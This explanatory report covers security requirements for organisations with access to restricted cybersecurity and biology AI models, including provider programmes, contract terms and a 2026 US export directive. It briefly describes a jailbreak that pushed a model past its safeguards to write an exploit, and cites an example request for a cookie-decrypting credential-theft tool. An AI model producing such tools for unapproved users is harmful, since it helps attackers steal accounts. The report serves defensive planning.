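# Security requirements for organisations that use sensitive AI technologies

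## What sensitive AI technologies are and how organisations get access to them

A sensitive AI technology is an AI model, or something made with one, that would give a criminal or a hostile state real help in doing serious harm. The same models are useful to people who write software, defend networks or develop medicines, so the companies that build them share them with organisations they have checked and approved. People who have not been approved could then get access through one of these organisations. For example, a thief who steals an employee's login can use the same model as the employee. The security requirements on these organisations, some contractual and some merely prudent, are meant to prevent this.

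The *provider* is the company that develops or hosts the technology and grants access to it. The *user organisation* is the company, agency or laboratory that uses it. A *restricted model* is a model, or a version of one with weaker safeguards, that the provider offers only to approved organisations or people. A *trusted-access programme* is the provider's scheme for vetting applicants and giving approved ones access to a restricted model.

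### What makes a model sensitive

Whether an AI model counts as sensitive depends on what a malicious person could do with it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, uses a version of this test in *Covered Models*, its list of models that carry extra conditions. A model goes on the list if it is substantially more capable than earlier ones and its abilities create elevated risk in the wrong hands. The two main areas of concern are cybersecurity and biology.

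In cybersecurity, the abilities needed for defence and attack are nearly the same, because both repairing a flaw in a program and breaking in through it require finding it first. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take human experts about 20 hours. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic opened to roughly 50 partners in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Anthropic has since released three newer Mythos models. Criminals were already using weaker models in 2025. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe a case that year in which a criminal used Anthropic's coding tool to automate reconnaissance,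 password harvesting and network break-ins, potentially at 17 or more organisations.

Biology poses the same difficulty, though the evidence is less direct. A model that can tell a scientist why a laboratory procedure failed might do the same for someone trying to make a pathogen. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offers its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind only to vetted institutions. It rates the model's biological and chemical capability as "High" but not "Critical". The tests behind that rating, described in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), are proxies. In one, the model has to diagnose errors that experts have inserted into laboratory protocols. A good score on that test does not prove that a novice could use the model to build a weapon.

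Some restricted models are ordinary models with safeguards removed. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the two as the same underlying model, with Fable open to everyone under strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and Mythos available only to approved organisations. Other restricted models get further training. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on its general model GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it to refuse less and to do certain specialised security tasks better. It offers the model through Daybreak, a trusted-access programme with two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds the specialised models, for jobs such as writing *exploits* (working attacks on a known flaw).

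Access restrictions on AI models can change quickly. In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the US administration, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. By August, it was available to general users with safeguards switched on. The number of user organisations is also likely to grow. When Anthropic enlarged Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that maintain critical software, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Most of them will have fewer security resources than a large bank.

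### What a user organisation can hold

Sign-in access is the simplest kind of access an organisation can have. An employee opens the provider's website or application, proves who they are and types a request. After sign-in, the provider's system issues a *session token*, a piece of data that keeps the employee signed in. Anyone who steals the token can act as that employee until it expires or someone cancels it.

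With API access, a program sends the requests instead. An API (application programming interface) is a channel through which one program calls another. Each request includes an *API key*, a secret string that lets the program call the model, and the provider charges the key's owner for the use. Passwords, session tokens and API keys are all *credentials*, meaning anything that proves identity to a computer system.

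Under both arrangements the model stays on the provider's servers or a cloud company's. Hurel and colleagues call such a model *closed*, meaning that users reach it only through controlled interfaces and the developer does not publish its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. An organisation that has a copy of the weights can run the model on its own machines, and so can anyone who copies the file. No provider monitors that use, and nobody can switch the model off. OpenAI and Anthropic list only hosted access routes for their cyber programmes, so the typical user organisation in those programmes has no weights to guard, but an organisation that has trained or adapted its own model for similar work does.

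Every user organisation holds outputs, which people tend to overlook. OpenAI reports in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, each of which could let an attacker gain higher privileges. Until the makers fix those flaws, the list is valuable even to an attacker who has never used the model. Once a copy of such a list, or of a file of weights, leaves the organisation, nobody can recall it, whereas an administrator can cancel a session or a key within minutes.

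### Who controls what

Besides the provider and the user organisation, access to a restricted model may involve a *cloud host*, such as Amazon's Bedrock service, that runs the model for its own customers. It may also involve a contractor whose staff work on the user organisation's behalf. The person who uses the model is the *named user*, whom the user organisation has individually approved to use it.

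Developers of sensitive AI technologies still decide who gets access when they offer them through cloud hosts and tool vendors. A customer who wants Daybreak through Bedrock needs OpenAI's approval, and Anthropic applies its conditions for Covered Models on every cloud platform that offers them. Cursor, a programming tool vendor that uses Claude models, helps its customers apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but according to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, the agreement is between the customer and Anthropic alone. Anthropic sets all the terms, and Cursor takes on none of Anthropic's obligations.

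The provider's approval, however, applies only to the organisation, which must then give its own users access. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that OpenAI checks the business and approves it for a tier, but this alone changes nothing for the people who work there, because the Daybreak controls are off by default. One of the organisation's administrators then turns access on for particular people and groups. For programs, an administrator turns it on for particular *projects*, which are compartments within the organisation's account, each with its own API keys. Anthropic similarly issues a grant to the organisation, which must then assign it to groups of its own people, as *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains.

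| Point between model and user | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| The model's training and its refusals | Provider |
| The servers that run the model | Provider or cloud host |
| Approval of the organisation | Provider |
| Which employees, contractors and programs have access | User organisation |
| Session tokens and API keys in daily use | User organisation, and any contractor that holds them |
| The laptop or server that sends the request | User organisation or contractor |
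| What happens to the answer | User organisation and named user |

OpenAI sets terms for the lower half of the table. A user organisation may use Daybreak only for internal security work, and may not resell it, embed it in a product or pass an outsider's requests through it. The user organisation agrees to these terms, but compliance depends on its own administrators.

### Four routes for a malicious actor

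A malicious actor can gain from a user organisation in four ways.

- Stealing credentials: an outsider obtains a password, session token or API key and uses the model as though they were its owner.
- Being or recruiting an *insider*: an employee or contractor with authorised access misuses it or lets someone else misuse it.
- Entering through a supplier: an attacker breaks into a company whose staff or software the user organisation has let into its systems, and comes in over that connection.
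- Copying weights or outputs: someone takes the files themselves and has no further need of access.

Real attacks combine these. Hurel and colleagues describe how, in 2025, attackers broke into the supplier of Drift, a sales chatbot, and stole the tokens that connected it to its customers' databases at the software company Salesforce. They used the tokens to copy large volumes of customer data, then searched that data for more credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud. The closest precedent for copied weights is from 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. As an example of an insider threat, Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers.

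None of these incidents happened at a customer of a restricted model. Hurel and colleagues were writing about outside evaluators, who test models on a developer's behalf and often have deeper access than customers do. They also say that some of the threats they list are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. The incidents show that each route works against organisations in general, but not how often anyone uses these routes against user organisations.

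### Why the provider's defences are not enough

With a restricted model, the provider has deliberately given up some of its ability to block bad requests, as it tries to do for the general public. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them in its public form and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI chose the requests to bring out this difference, so the gap must be smaller for ordinary security work, but these are the requests an attacker would care about. One published example is a request for a tool that gets round the password store on Apple computers and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Of the four set-ups OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it. Browsers keep session tokens in cookies, so a person who stole one account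 with access to this model could use the model to steal other accounts.

The provider also has difficulty telling who is sending a request. Anthropic ties approval under its programme to an organisation's ID number, and an OpenAI key belongs to a project. Any request with a valid key from an approved project passes the provider's access check, even if the key is stolen. The provider can look at other clues, such as the network address a request came from or a pattern over time, and Anthropic retains prompts and answers for at least 30 days because some misuse shows up only across many requests. But a thief's requests may look much like the key owner's. For example, penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weak points, routinely ask for working exploits. Their prompts may not show whether the target's owner agreed to the attack, because that agreement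 is in a separate contract.

Providers still keep some defences. OpenAI trains GPT-Rosalind to refuse requests that would meaningfully enable a biological weapon, Daybreak Red does not remove every refusal, and a provider can revoke access when it finds abuse. These measures address flagrant requests and customers who have already misused the technology, but the user organisation has to handle the cases in between. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Alex Goller of Illumio, a security company, as saying that enforcement for AI agents (models that take actions through software tools) "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". Illumio sells products for controlling such infrastructure, so Goller has a commercial interest in this view. However, OpenAI similarly advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments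 and to specify which systems and actions are in scope.

### The basic controls, and an example organisation

The example from here on is an invented software supplier with 600 staff. Forty of them are named users who sign in to a restricted cybersecurity model to look for flaws in the company's products. Three automated code-scanning pipelines call the same model by API. The supplier has no copy of the model's weights, but it has a growing collection of outputs, many of which describe unrepaired flaws in software that its customers are running.

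Suppose one of the 40, an engineer, has two weeks to check the billing product. When she signs in, *authentication* confirms that she is who she claims to be. *Authorisation* then determines what she may do, which is to use the restricted model on the billing code. Under the rule of *least privilege*, each person or program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. The engineer therefore cannot open the code of other products or create API keys, and her access to the model ends after the two weeks.

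If someone steals her session on the third day, authentication has failed, but the other two controls limit the loss. The thief can read the billing code but no other product's code, and cannot create a key to use later. They can still use the restricted model at full capability until the session ends. Least privilege can reduce how many people's sessions are worth stealing, here from 600 to 40, and for how long, but it does not make the model less capable for a thief who gets in.

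The three pipelines also each need their own project and API key. A program cannot touch a security key or answer a phone, so its API key is usually its only proof of identity. If all three pipelines share one key, a leak from any of them exposes everything the key gives access to, and cancelling the key stops all the scanning. If each has its own, the supplier can cancel the leaked key and leave the other two pipelines running.

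## What providers and governments require of user organisations

Providers include several of these controls in the terms on which they approve a customer. Some terms are exact, such as a 24-hour deadline for reporting unauthorised access, but the customer has to interpret others. The US federal government has mostly let providers set the conditions for using their models. The exception came in June 2026, when for 18 days it required a licence before any foreign national could use two of Anthropic's models.

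### OpenAI's life-sciences models

OpenAI relies heavily on its customers to keep GPT-Rosalind away from malicious users. It trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, and its June 2026 system card names trusted access as the model's primary safeguard. OpenAI's flagship models have automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time, but the company chose not to run them on GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The model still refuses flagrant requests, and OpenAI looks for signs of misuse afterwards. But someone who steals a customer's login and asks an ordinary-looking question about a laboratory procedure will probably get an answer.

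An organisation that wants the model must show that it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form, lists the other criteria:

- access only for individuals with a defined, approved need
- least privilege, and timely revocation of access
- protection against account compromise and unauthorised access
- controls on insider risk and misuse, and a process for reporting misconduct
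- a designated individual who is accountable for safety and oversight

OpenAI also expects "enterprise-grade security systems", a phrase that the form does not define.

The person who submits the form certifies that the answers are accurate, passes a government ID check and supplies basic information about the business. OpenAI also runs business verification and compliance screening on applicants outside government. These checks can establish that the organisation exists and that the applicant belongs to it, but not how quickly it removes a departing scientist's access. For requirements of that kind, OpenAI appears to depend largely on *attestation*, the user organisation's own formal statement that it meets a requirement.

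After approving access, OpenAI tries to monitor for unresolved security concerns, lapses in the required access controls, and material changes in who uses the model or for what. If it finds any, it can ask for information, require fixes, or restrict or revoke access.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access as of November 2026. Discovery is for everyday scientific work and uses Rosalind 5.5 with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier biology and adds a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. The June system card predates that model, so its account of the safeguards may not hold for both tiers. Approval for Discovery does not carry over to Research, and an organisation needs separate approval to call either tier's models by API. Both tiers cover only internal work by authorised personnel. At a university, approval of one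 laboratory does not extend to other departments.

Someone with authority to represent the organisation can apply for access to GPT-Rosalind, but a verified owner or administrator of its account must accept the terms and authorise activation. In workspaces with custom roles, an administrator can accidentally give access to the wrong people, because a person may hold several roles and a role that allows GPT-Rosalind overrides another that has it switched off. OpenAI therefore advises administrators to review every role a person holds, whether directly or through a group.

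A separate programme lets organisations use OpenAI's general models for biology. Its published terms are more specific than the GPT-Rosalind criteria, although the models are less specialised. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to report any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or breach of terms to OpenAI within 24 hours. They must name someone to lead on insider threats and oversee use of the programme. They must also have basic insider controls, such as periodic access reviews, background checks "where appropriate", and separation of duties, which means that no single person controls every step of a sensitive action. GPT-Rosalind customers agree to further service terms after OpenAI approves them as customers, and those terms may be equally specific.

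### OpenAI's cybersecurity programme

Daybreak began in early 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, and OpenAI has restructured it repeatedly since. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* describes an early expansion that added tiers for people willing to verify themselves as defenders. Enterprise DNA (2026) dates the division into Blue and Red to 10 August. OpenAI has since added another approval step at the top, so only Red organisations approved specifically for GPT-6 Cyber can use that model.

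Blue approval is enough for OpenAI to relax the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but it relaxes them on the newer GPT-6.2 models only for organisations with Red. A security team with Blue approval may therefore find that a newer, more capable model refuses work that an older one performed. The team must then either stay on the older model or apply for Red, which has stricter conditions.

An organisation applies through one of its administrators, who submits the request and describes the defensive work it plans to do. If OpenAI asks for business verification, Persona, an identity-checking company, emails the organisation's contact to carry it out. OpenAI then does its own eligibility checks, decides on a tier and names the accounts and models that the approval covers. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and go through an identity check.

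Two of the conditions for the upper tiers are technical. A Red organisation must enforce *single sign-on*, where staff reach every service through one login controlled by their employer, so that closing one account cuts off access to them all. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also requires *IP allowlisting* on API access, so it accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has registered. A stolen API key therefore won't work from any other address, but it would still work for an intruder who sends requests from one of the registered machines.

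Allowlisting would mean some work for the supplier in the example. If its three pipelines run on rented cloud machines whose addresses change every day, it must route their traffic through a fixed address before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. But OpenAI can check this condition without relying on the customer's word, because it can see where requests come from. It gives a customer access only after verifying the required security setup.

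*Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian edition of OpenAI's application form for trusted cybersecurity access, includes the contract terms in English as they stood in August 2026. The customer may give access only to its own personnel with a valid need, and it is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved credentials. It must notify OpenAI immediately if it reasonably suspects unauthorised use. It must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties arising from any use of the credentials that breaks the terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.

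If a thief used one of the supplier's keys to attack another company, and that company sued OpenAI, the supplier could have to pay because the attack was not an approved use. However, the clause does not mention theft, and a court might read it more narrowly. Because the liability is uncapped, a firm of 600 people has good reason to ask a lawyer and an insurer to read the terms before enabling the model.

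Government bodies get a separate version. Contractors and security vendors may use it only to support approved government work, not for their own corporate security or commercial products. A contractor that does both kinds of work needs two approvals and must keep the two kinds of work separate.

OpenAI has also changed the conditions for individuals. It told them to register a hardware-backed passkey by 1 September 2026 or lose their special access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, and later extended the deadline to 1 October for existing users. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI was tightening its limits on high-risk entities and jurisdictions at the same time. OpenAI also seems to have relaxed its rule on failed identity checks. An earlier support reply, in the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification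 despite Persona Success*, ruled out retries and appeals, but applicants can now try again if the verification page offers another attempt.

OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. A user organisation that hires a freelance researcher should therefore do its own checks, even if the researcher already has individual approval. That approval also does not entitle the researcher to use the organisation's account.

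With so many changes in one year, someone at the user organisation has to keep reading the terms. OpenAI can change the biology programme's terms by posting a new version online, and customers accept the change by continuing to use the programme.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing mainly for the importance of their software. On 2 June 2026, it added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The new members are based in over 15 countries and include companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

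Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but Anthropic has not published them. Secrecy has some benefit, because attackers could use a public checklist to learn which defences to expect. However, prospective partners cannot prepare for requirements they have not seen, and outsiders cannot judge whether the requirements would stop someone using a stolen session token or a dishonest contractor. These problems will matter more as Anthropic carries out its plan to give many more organisations Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks through its Cyber Verification Program.

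Anthropic publishes a list of the models it restricts. In November 2026, it listed Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 as available only to approved partners. The published conditions for these models mostly concern how long Anthropic keeps customers' data and how it reviews that data. They do not cover how partners should protect their laptops, accounts or keys.

Anthropic is also drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners that would score *jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. The draft criteria are how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. Stolen access is a different problem, because a thief with a Mythos user's login has little need of a jailbreak.

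### The US directive of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* reports that the order set up a voluntary arrangement and expressly disclaimed any power to make developers get licences for their models. The government gets up to 30 days with a new model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An approved user organisation may therefore wait up to a month longer for a new model, but the order imposes no security rules on it.

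Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls instead. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which lets the department require a single company to get a licence for a particular export. The letter covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

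Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm. It had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American organisations with no foreign staff. Its other models were not affected, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

#### The stated basis

The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the concern about foreign military intelligence reasonable given the models' reported abilities, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person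 regardless of country.

The letter did not describe the specific threat. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with weaker models. Many of them found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

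Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the department had acted without an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

#### How it ended

The restrictions were lifted in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The waiver also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

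On 30 June, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Glasswing partners outside the initial group of US organisations waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the reversal to Anthropic's security commitments. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models, share information about jailbreaks quickly, and put staff and computing power into joint research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but blocks harmless coding requests more often. None of these commitments places a new security duty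 on customers.

#### Whether it could happen again

It is unclear whether the government had the power to do this. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a *deemed export* to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access, and this suggests that BIS does not already have it.

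Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might argue that access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology, since a user could send a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a technique called *distillation*. The essay finds this argument weak because the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

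The argument is much less helpful to an organisation that holds weights, because the essay accepts that access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. If the government placed export controls on a model's weights, an employer that let a foreign engineer copy them in its US office could be making an export.

The episode raises two practical matters for user organisations without weights. The first is knowing their users' nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers as well as developers to consider whether they need controls on this. Suppose 7 of the supplier's 40 named users are foreign nationals. If a future directive lets the provider keep serving everyone else, the supplier will have to identify those 7 and remove their access the same day. It should take legal advice before collecting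 this information, because employment and privacy laws may limit what it can ask. It should also find out how its contractors would be treated, because the June waiver, as Mayer Brown describes it, covered "foreign national employees".

User organisations also have to decide what to do when a model becomes unavailable. The supplier's three pipelines would have stopped on a Friday evening without warning. Anthropic's other models kept running, so a customer that had already tested its scanning on one of them could have carried on, though it would probably have found fewer flaws. That preparation takes a few days of an engineer's time and would be just as useful if the provider suspended the supplier's account over a stolen key.

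### Rules attached to chips

Governments can also attach security conditions to the hardware that runs a model. BIS tried this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule let buyers and countries get the most advanced US models and large clusters of AI chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures. The rule also extended export controls to model weights.

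Exporters would have had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced two days earlier that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown describes the outcome as a policy of non-enforcement. The difference could matter to a data-centre operator that plans years ahead, because the government can revive an unenforced rule faster than it can write a new one. Either way, a data-centre contract or compliance guide from early 2025 that relies on the rule's security conditions is out of date.

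Other US export controls depend on who the end-user is, regardless of its security. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that face special restrictions, and added 143 names to it in March, September and October 2025. That September, it also published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports that BIS suspended the rule soon afterwards. An organisation that rents computing from an overseas data centre would still benefit from checking who owns the data centre, because under such a rule a change of shareholders could make it a restricted host.

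### Which requirements can be tested

A requirement is specific enough to test if two competent assessors who examined the same organisation would reach the same conclusion. Enforced single sign-on meets this standard because an assessor can try to get into the account without going through the company login. Assessors can test IP allowlisting by sending a request from an unregistered address, and the 24-hour notice by comparing the time when someone first suspected a problem with the time of the message to OpenAI.

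"Enterprise-grade security" is too vague to assess consistently, because one assessor might accept a certificate from an auditor and another might insist on hardware keys for all staff. "Timely" revocation is also vague, though less so. If the supplier's engineer finishes her two weeks on the billing product on a Friday, the terms do not settle whether removing her access the following Wednesday is soon enough. "Immediately", in the Daybreak terms, sounds stricter than a 24-hour deadline but is harder to check.

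Vague wording lets a five-person laboratory and a drug company meet the same criterion by different means, and it does not go out of date when attackers change their methods. But the customer takes on a risk when it signs, because under the Daybreak terms it is a material breach to give false or misleading information in the application or to fail to report that an answer is no longer true. The customer can protect itself by replacing each vague phrase with a specific figure, such as "we remove access within one working day", and attesting to that. It can then check the statement every month and keep a record to show OpenAI if asked.

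| Programme | Specific enough to test | Left to the user organisation, or unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | ID and business checks; a designated accountable individual; internal use only; separate approval for each tier and for the API | "Enterprise-grade security"; "timely" revocation; how far to take least privilege; which insider-risk controls to have |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Notice to OpenAI within 24 hours; a named lead for insider threats | How often to review access; when background checks are "appropriate" |
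| Daybreak Blue, individuals | Minimum age of 18; paid plan; identity check; hardware key | How to document permission to test a system |
| Daybreak, all organisations | Application by an administrator; internal use only | What counts as a "valid need"; how fast "immediately" is |
| Daybreak Red, in addition | Enforced single sign-on | Nothing further published |
| GPT-6 Cyber, in addition | Separate approval for the model; IP allowlisting for API access by default | Nothing further published |
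| Project Glasswing and the Mythos models | Anthropic's approval; 30-day data retention | All security requirements for partners, which Anthropic has not published |
| US directive of 12 June 2026 (withdrawn 30 June) | No access for foreign nationals without a licence | How to establish each user's nationality |

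## Deciding how much protection is needed

Providers leave many decisions to the user organisation, including how often to review access and how far to take least privilege. The right answers depend on what the organisation holds and who would want it. It can work them out in five steps:

1. List everything it holds, or would hold, that a malicious actor could use.
2. Estimate the harm a thief could do with each item.
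3. Name the attackers who are likely to want those items.
4. Choose a level of protection that would probably stop them.
5. Decide whether to accept the access at all.

The organisation's last step is to decide whether to accept the access, because it cannot judge whether the access is worth having until it knows what protecting it would cost. If the cost is too high, the organisation can refuse the access or reduce what it holds by having fewer accounts, keeping shorter lists of flaws and not holding model weights.

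### What the organisation could lose

The supplier would list its 40 named users' accounts, its three API keys and its outputs. Suppose the outputs describe 120 unfixed flaws in products that 900 customers run. The harm from losing each item depends on what a thief could do with it and for how long. The supplier can cancel a stolen session or key, but a stolen list of flaws stays useful to the thief until every customer has installed the fixes, so losing the list may do the most harm.

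The usual mistake at this stage is to leave items out of the inventory. Engineers paste descriptions of flaws into chat messages and bug trackers, and these copies are rarely as well protected as the original. For a company of this size, a careful inventory might take a security lead and someone from each product team several days. The harm estimates can be rough, since they are mainly used to show which items need the most protection.

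### Who might attack, and how hard

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), provides a scale for the next two steps. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal weights and sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The classes run from OC1 to OC5 (OC for "operational capacity"). Each has a matching security level (SL), so a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker.

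| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate size of the operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor authentication, single sign-on, least privilege |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Reviews of suppliers' security, outside security tests, regular staff training |
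| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access | An insider-threat programme, continual penetration testing, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Integrity tests for some employees, a ban on unauthorised devices, four independent layers |
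| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures in the levels below it. The classes describe operations, so one group can mount operations in several classes. A skilled criminal gang that attacks thousands of companies at once is mounting only an OC2 operation against each. The supplier should therefore ask how much anyone would spend on attacking it in particular.

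Cheap attacks can pose a high risk if there are enough of them. RAND's experts rated how likely a single operation was to succeed, but an organisation may face many. If 50 opportunists a year attacked the supplier independently, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one got in would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Some attacks need hardly any skill. Experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) thought that even OC1 attackers could steal AI research know-how by exploiting exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees and staff tricked into helping. These attacks work mainly because of the defender's mistakes, and the same mistakes would expose a model login.

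Neither report prescribes a level for a particular organisation. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An organisation that has to stop a dishonest employee therefore needs at least some SL3 measures. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over the details of SL3. They disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 attacker.

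In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unachievable, though the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) now describes controls for it, such as keeping weights on a network with no outside connections. Few user organisations could implement such controls. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that even the leading AI developers face threats from states that no company can handle alone. Some of the paper's contributors work for a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, but RAND also expected SL5 to require help from national security agencies.

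### What carries over to hosted access

RAND wrote its levels for developers protecting weights and left the misuse of legitimate API access out of scope. An organisation that only has hosted access can still use the attacker classes unchanged, along with most of the measures for staff, devices, networks, suppliers and incident response. The provider is responsible for the measures for storing weights and for making the model resist hostile inputs.

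RAND's confidence in each level does not carry over as well. It chose the measures to stop the theft of weights, so a supplier that adopts the relevant parts of SL3 cannot assume that an OC3 attacker will fail to steal a login. One reason is that some of RAND's stronger measures, such as hardware limits on how fast data can leave, work because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Such limits would do little to stop the theft of an API key, which is a short string of text.

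The report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applies more closely to outputs. Research know-how is spread across documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can give it away in a short conversation. The same is true of a serious software flaw. The report's main remedy is to divide the information so that few people know all of it. It also allows an organisation to protect some things more than others, so the supplier could guard its list of flaws more closely than its ordinary email.

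### How deeper access changes the risk

Hurel and colleagues developed an Access–Risk Matrix that compares types of access to a closed model. They rate a risk as high if the access is the main thing that makes an attack possible, medium if it helps substantially, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The table shows part of their matrix.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Harmful use | Stolen credentials | Access that continues after approval ends |
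|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading answers | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the weights | High | Not applicable | Medium | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing the weights | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Using the computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The supplier is in the first row, while a laboratory that runs and adapts its own model is in all four. Even in the first row, an attacker could steal the model by training another one on its answers (distillation).

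The recommended controls become stronger as access gets deeper. Everyone needs multi-factor authentication, hardware security keys, least privilege and credentials that expire automatically. For access to weights, Hurel and colleagues add security screening of personnel, hardware that isolates the model from the rest of the computer, and working environments that block file exports.

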